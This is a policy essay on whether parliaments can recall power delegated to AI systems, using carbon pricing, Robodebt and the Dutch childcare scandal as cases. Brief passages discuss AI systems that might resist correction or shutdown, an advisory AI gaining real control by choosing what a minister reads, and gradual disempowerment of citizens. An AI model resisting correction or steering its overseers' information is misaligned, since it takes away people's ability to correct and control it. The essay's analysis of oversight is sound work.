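Members of parliament argue about only a few of the numbers in a policy and trust officials and party colleagues with the rest. Suppose a carbon-pricing system has 200 settings. A committee that spent a morning on each would need 200 mornings, more than most committees have in a year. Most settings won't be worth the time. Engineers can find the important ones by varying each setting across the range of values that informed people defend and seeing how far the price moves. Perhaps twelve would move it by more than 5 per cent. The committee could decide those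 twelve in a few weeks, and the ministry could publish the others.

This test can miss a setting that barely affects the average price but changes who pays it. The engineers should also report how each setting affects different groups, such as rural drivers and people who heat with gas. Someone independent of the supplier should choose the ranges to test, because a supplier that tested discount rates only between 2.9 and 3.1 per cent would find that the rate hardly matters.

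Settings also interact, so a parliament that voted on them one at a time might end up with a carbon price that few members wanted. Twelve settings with three options each can be combined in 531,441 ways, too many to vote on individually. It would be easier if the system worked out five or six price paths from different sets of assumptions, each with an estimate of who would pay and when. Parties could campaign for one of them, and parliament could enact the winner, leaving the system only small adjustments.

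A language model can't offer parliament a complete list in this way, because its attitudes to risk or fairness are spread through billions of numbers that nobody can read as settings. A ministry can test it on sample dilemmas, as Engel and his colleagues did, and show members the answers, but the model may later face a dilemma that nobody thought to test. That is another reason to have a model propose a pricing rule for parliament to enact, rather than set the price itself.

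## Whether delegated power can be taken back in practice

Even a parliament that carefully chose a carbon-pricing system's settings may later want the power back, because the system works badly or voters have changed their minds. To stay sovereign, a people needs a way to recall its delegate that doesn't depend on the delegate. A legal right of recall isn't enough. Parliament must also be able to notice that something is going wrong, judge whether the system is to blame, decide to act, and then do without the system. If it loses any one of these abilities, it may be unable to use the right. For example, a government might know that its dam software is faulty and have the votes to remove it, but keep it because the last engineer who could work the gates by hand has retired.

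### Formal and real authority

The right to decide and control over the decision often belong to different people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

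In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects, at least one of which would be very bad for the principal. She finds out what each project would do with probability *E*, and the agent finds out with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite, which on average is worth α*B* to her, where α measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his recommendation because a blind choice could be much worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. Before counting the cost of finding out, she can expect

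*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The agent has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of decisions, although the principal could legally overrule it in all of them. Suppose the principal is a ministry and the agent is a carbon-pricing system that finds the answer 90 per cent of the time. Let α be 0.7 and *B* be 100.

| Decisions the ministry understands | Decisions the system effectively makes | Expected value to the ministry |
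|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 92.6 |
| 40% | 54% | 77.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 66.7 |

The ministry's legal powers are the same in all three rows.

The model also explains why a sensible ministry might let its own expertise lapse. Understanding a decision, instead of relying on the system, is worth *B*(1 − *e*α) to the ministry. If the system finds the answer half the time and α is 0.7, that comes to 65. If the system improves until it finds the answer 95 per cent of the time and α is 0.9, the value falls to 14.5, and the treasury will start to question how many climate economists the ministry employs. Dismissing them saves money as long as the system stays that good. But if a new version of the system serves the ministry's aims less well, a ministry without economists will go on approving the system's prices.

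Real authority also shifts to the agent when the principal is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several principals must all agree before they intervene. A statute that required a minister and a parliamentary committee to agree before suspending the system would therefore make recall harder, even if it were meant as a safeguard. It would be safer to require both to agree before the system gets new powers but let either suspend it, though steelmakers would then have less reason to trust the carbon price.

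Control also shifts to whoever decides what the principal reads. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives an example from China's Tang dynasty. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors needed to send military orders quickly, so they bypassed the slow civil service and had court eunuchs carry the documents. In time the eunuchs were choosing which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. They didn't always need to falsify anything to do this. An AI system that searches a ministry's files, summarises them and drafts the minister's replies is in a similar position, even if its official role is only to advise.

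### Noticing that something is wrong

A flood is hard to miss, but Parliament will learn of an error such as a carbon price set 5 per cent too high only if someone measures and reports it.

Niu suspects that well-run governments may be the worst at letting the public find out about AI failures. Niu found that, across many countries from 2016 to 2024, states with more administrative capacity and more digital services had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI. These states may fix failures internally before anyone outside hears of them, but they may also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish the two explanations. Niu presents the analysis only as a test of whether the idea is plausible. If the idea is right, a parliament can't take a low number of public failures as proof that its AI systems are working.

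### Judging the system

Most governments rely on an official to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasize that officials can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes from earlier research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do what any of these policies asks.

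One problem is that an agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Explanations of the system's answers don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong answers more. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches three times as often as the matches were right. Green also thinks a human overseer makes a bad system look safe and draws blame away from the people who bought it. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators.

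More recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts about people's ability to judge a system. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food assistance. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 per cent correctly, and those with a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate answered 76 per cent correctly. But on easy questions, which most could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two thirds. They also failed to use some good advice, answering only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct. Their opinions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

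These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims for the state, but officials with the same difficulty couldn't tell parliament when a system had gone wrong. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, reports a similar result among bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany who made lending and hiring decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow the advice whether or not its designers had made the AI fair.

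People don't always defer to algorithms, however. In *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of excessive trust in algorithms, and a later version of their research found none among 1,345 civil servants. That test took place shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, which may have made the civil servants more careful. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time and several in which they often overrode them. Green argues that people who override algorithms usually make things worse, but *Man and machine*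 mentions a group of judges who did better than the algorithm.

Advice can also change officials' work in ways nobody planned. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave staff at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, hoping they would spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. The staff changed their behaviour, but not as intended.

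Training may help people judge when to rely on an AI's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets used the algorithm's advice more sensibly than members of the public of similar age and education. They had studied AI and military decision-making, but they had also chosen to become officers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their training. Too little trust can be as dangerous as too much. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

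Nearly all this evidence is about people who check one decision at a time. A parliament considering whether to recall a system can spend months examining thousands of decisions, which is easier where the results can be measured, as they can at the dam. Green therefore proposes that institutions do more of the judging. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm and its human overseers work well together, and win approval after a public review. A legislature could ask for the same evidence each year, but there would be little to publish about a system that sets the pension age.

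### Deciding to act

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and based debts on averaged incomes, failed for a different reason. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, charged to more than 400,000 people. The government had warnings. People inside government knew from the start that the scheme conflicted with social security law, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, though an appeal might have led to a binding public ruling, and it kept raising debts this way for more than two years.

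Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been technically easy to end, because its calculation was simple and the department had raised debts without it before. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) examines the checks that "did not or could not" stop it, including lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner. In 2020 the government settled a class action and wiped the debts it had calculated by averaging income, and the prime minister apologised that June, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. The commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

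The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a small error or a missing signature. From 2013 a program helped choose which claims to check, and it gave claimants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring claims couldn't see what had raised the score.

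Here too, people spoke up early, in 2017, when a lawyer inside the tax authority advised it to compensate one group of parents and the national ombudsman criticised how it had treated them. But the highest administrative court accepted the authority's demands for full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the state had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

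Software was only part of the problem in the Dutch affair, since people wrote and enforced the harsh rules. In both countries, the people who could stop the scheme had reasons to continue it. Australian ministers had promised savings, and Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher line on fraud. The correction came largely from outsiders, including claimants who sued in Australia and journalists and members of parliament who pursued the Dutch case. A right of recall that only the responsible minister could use would therefore have done little good.

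A faulty carbon price would probably meet resistance sooner. It would affect every driver at once, while the victims of both scandals were scattered, often poor, and easy to dismiss as cheats.

### Doing without the system

Officials lose skills they don't use. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) calls this dependency, and warns that it limits how far a government can reverse a delegation. *Routinized Deference* (2025) looks for the effect in American child protection between 2010 and 2023. After agencies adopted algorithms to screen reports of abuse, they didn't investigate more families, but the share of cases in which they confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. The study attributes the fall to busy staff who stopped analysing cases and started checking the algorithm's results. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because the algorithms changed which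 families the agencies investigated.

Engineers call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost notes that nobody yet knows whether a system capable enough to resist could be made reliably corrigible. Tests of a model's actual goals are imperfect, so a government can't be sure in advance that a system will accept correction. For a system that sets a carbon price, the more ordinary danger is that officials can shut it down easily but won't know what to do next.

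Rost also argues that when a system is far more capable than the people it governs, checks that used to be independent begin to fail together, because they all rely on the same ability to oversee the system. This can happen on a small scale in a ministry that dismisses its climate economists, since it loses the people who would have noticed a bad price, worked out the cause and set a better one.

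### Whether officials are any easier to recall

A supporter of delegation can reply that governments have never found it easy to take power back from human officials. The sociologist Max Weber thought that a fully established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy. Losing one can also be disastrous. In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq dismissed senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from the ministries, which lost many of the people who knew how to run the country. Robodebt and the Dutch affair also happened in departments with many human staff.

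This reply is right that an AI system needs to be about as easy to recall as the officials it would replace. In some respects it could be easier, because it has no employment contract and engineers can restore last year's version in an afternoon if they have kept a copy.

But a new government rarely needs to dismiss its officials to change a policy. It can give the same economists a new target, and they will use what they learned under the old one. If that knowledge is in a supplier's model instead, the government may lose it when the contract ends. Officials can also object, testify and warn outsiders, as the Dutch lawyer and the Australian tribunal member tried to do. Their warnings failed for years, but the record of them later helped show what had gone wrong.

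### When a state needs its people less

A government staffed by people also needs the cooperation of many citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need is one of the main reasons states serve their people at all. Citizens control the state openly when they vote, but the state also needs them to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army and police. It can't treat them too badly without risking their cooperation. Soldiers and police officers, for example, can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

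If AI did most of this work, and taxes on AI companies paid for most of what the state does, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. Nobody would have to plan the change, because each ministry would automate to save money and each country would do so to keep up with its rivals. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state did. Parliament would still have the legal right to recall every system, but its members would have weaker reasons to use it on the public's behalf.

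*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so the fear of losing control could cause a political upheaval long before control is lost. Jedlička's argument gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is not reassuring, because he expects that the conflict could be severe.

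Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder for people to organise, and that automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Whether people can take power back therefore depends largely on whether they object while the state still needs them.

The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people in most rich democracies pay less in tax than they cost the state, and very few serve in the army, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on everyone else's work. Even so, such cases suggest that elections give citizens some power that doesn't depend on their economic or military contribution.

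The argument gives parliament little reason to reject a reservoir system, but much more reason to avoid automating the tax office, the police and the army within a few years of each other. Parliament should therefore track how much power it has delegated in total, as well as review each system separately.

### Who else controls the delegate

Even a ministry that keeps its own experts may share control of its AI system with the company that made the model. The American government and Anthropic have been fighting over this in court. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

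On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

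The majority's worry applies equally to the supplier of a carbon-pricing system. But if suppliers could set no limits at all, a government that wanted to spy on its own citizens would face one fewer obstacle. Neither side's position puts the public in charge, because voters didn't choose the company's directors and may not have known what the Pentagon wanted. A legislature could settle the matter by writing the ban on mass surveillance into law, which would bind the government whichever model it used.

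OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the version that OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A ministry that used such a model would be giving orders within limits that a private company had set and could change. Some of those limits might protect citizens, for example if a minister asked for help rigging a recall vote. Because the document is public, members of parliament can at least read it before they approve a contract.

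The contract can then fix the model version, require months of notice before any change, and let the ministry keep using the old version while it looks for another supplier. It should also require the company to report any private request from a minister to change how the system behaves, so that the change counts as a public override.

### What it costs to keep the power

A parliament can keep its right of recall usable in several ways, all of which cost money. A ministry should subtract these costs from any savings it claims from an AI system.

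The easiest way to make delegated power revocable is to give it an expiry date. But if the delegated decision is a carbon price, an expiry date makes the price less certain for anyone planning a twenty-year investment, and renewal can become a habit. In 2008, the US Congress granted a temporary power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines forced debates, and in 2024 Congress shortened the next term to two years. But a renewal vote is much less useful if the alternative to the system no longer exists.

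That alternative consists mostly of people, who need real work to stay competent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. A pensions office could likewise have staff decide some claims by hand. Suppose it handles a million claims a year, at £40 each by hand or £2 each by software. Full automation would save £38 million. Having staff decide a random 5 per cent by hand would reduce that saving by £1.9 million, but the office would keep trained staff and could regularly compare their decisions with the software's. The staff would have to decide before they saw the software's answer, since Green reports that this order can improve people's use of algorithms. The claimants in the sample would wait longer, and some would get a worse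 decision.

A dozen economists could calculate their own carbon price every quarter and publish it beside the system's. Their salaries would be trivial next to the carbon revenue. The ministry might struggle to recruit good people to calculate a price that nobody pays, so it could let them set the real price for one quarter every few years.

Rehearsals test whether the reserve staff can take over. The engineers at the dam could switch the system off for a week every summer and run the gates themselves. They would probably waste some water. A dry week in July would be little evidence of how they would handle a storm in November, so they would also need to practise on recorded floods. Someone other than the supplier should choose the dates, preferably at short notice.

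A second supplier gives the ministry an alternative if the first raises its prices or withdraws or changes its model. Running two systems at once could nearly double the cost, and when they disagree someone has to work out which is wrong. A second supplier may also offer less protection than it appears to, because two contractors can rent the same underlying model from the same company. The ministry would have to ask which model each contractor uses, and insist on owning its data in a form that any supplier could use.

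Public ownership best protects a state from dependence on a company, because no company can withdraw or alter a copy of the model that the state holds and runs on its own computers. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a public one might soon fall behind. Downloading a model that its developer has released costs much less, but the state then inherits the developer's training choices. Ownership also gives more control to ministers, including those whom voters may want to remove. A public body that answers to parliament, rather than to the ministry that uses the model, would be a safer owner.
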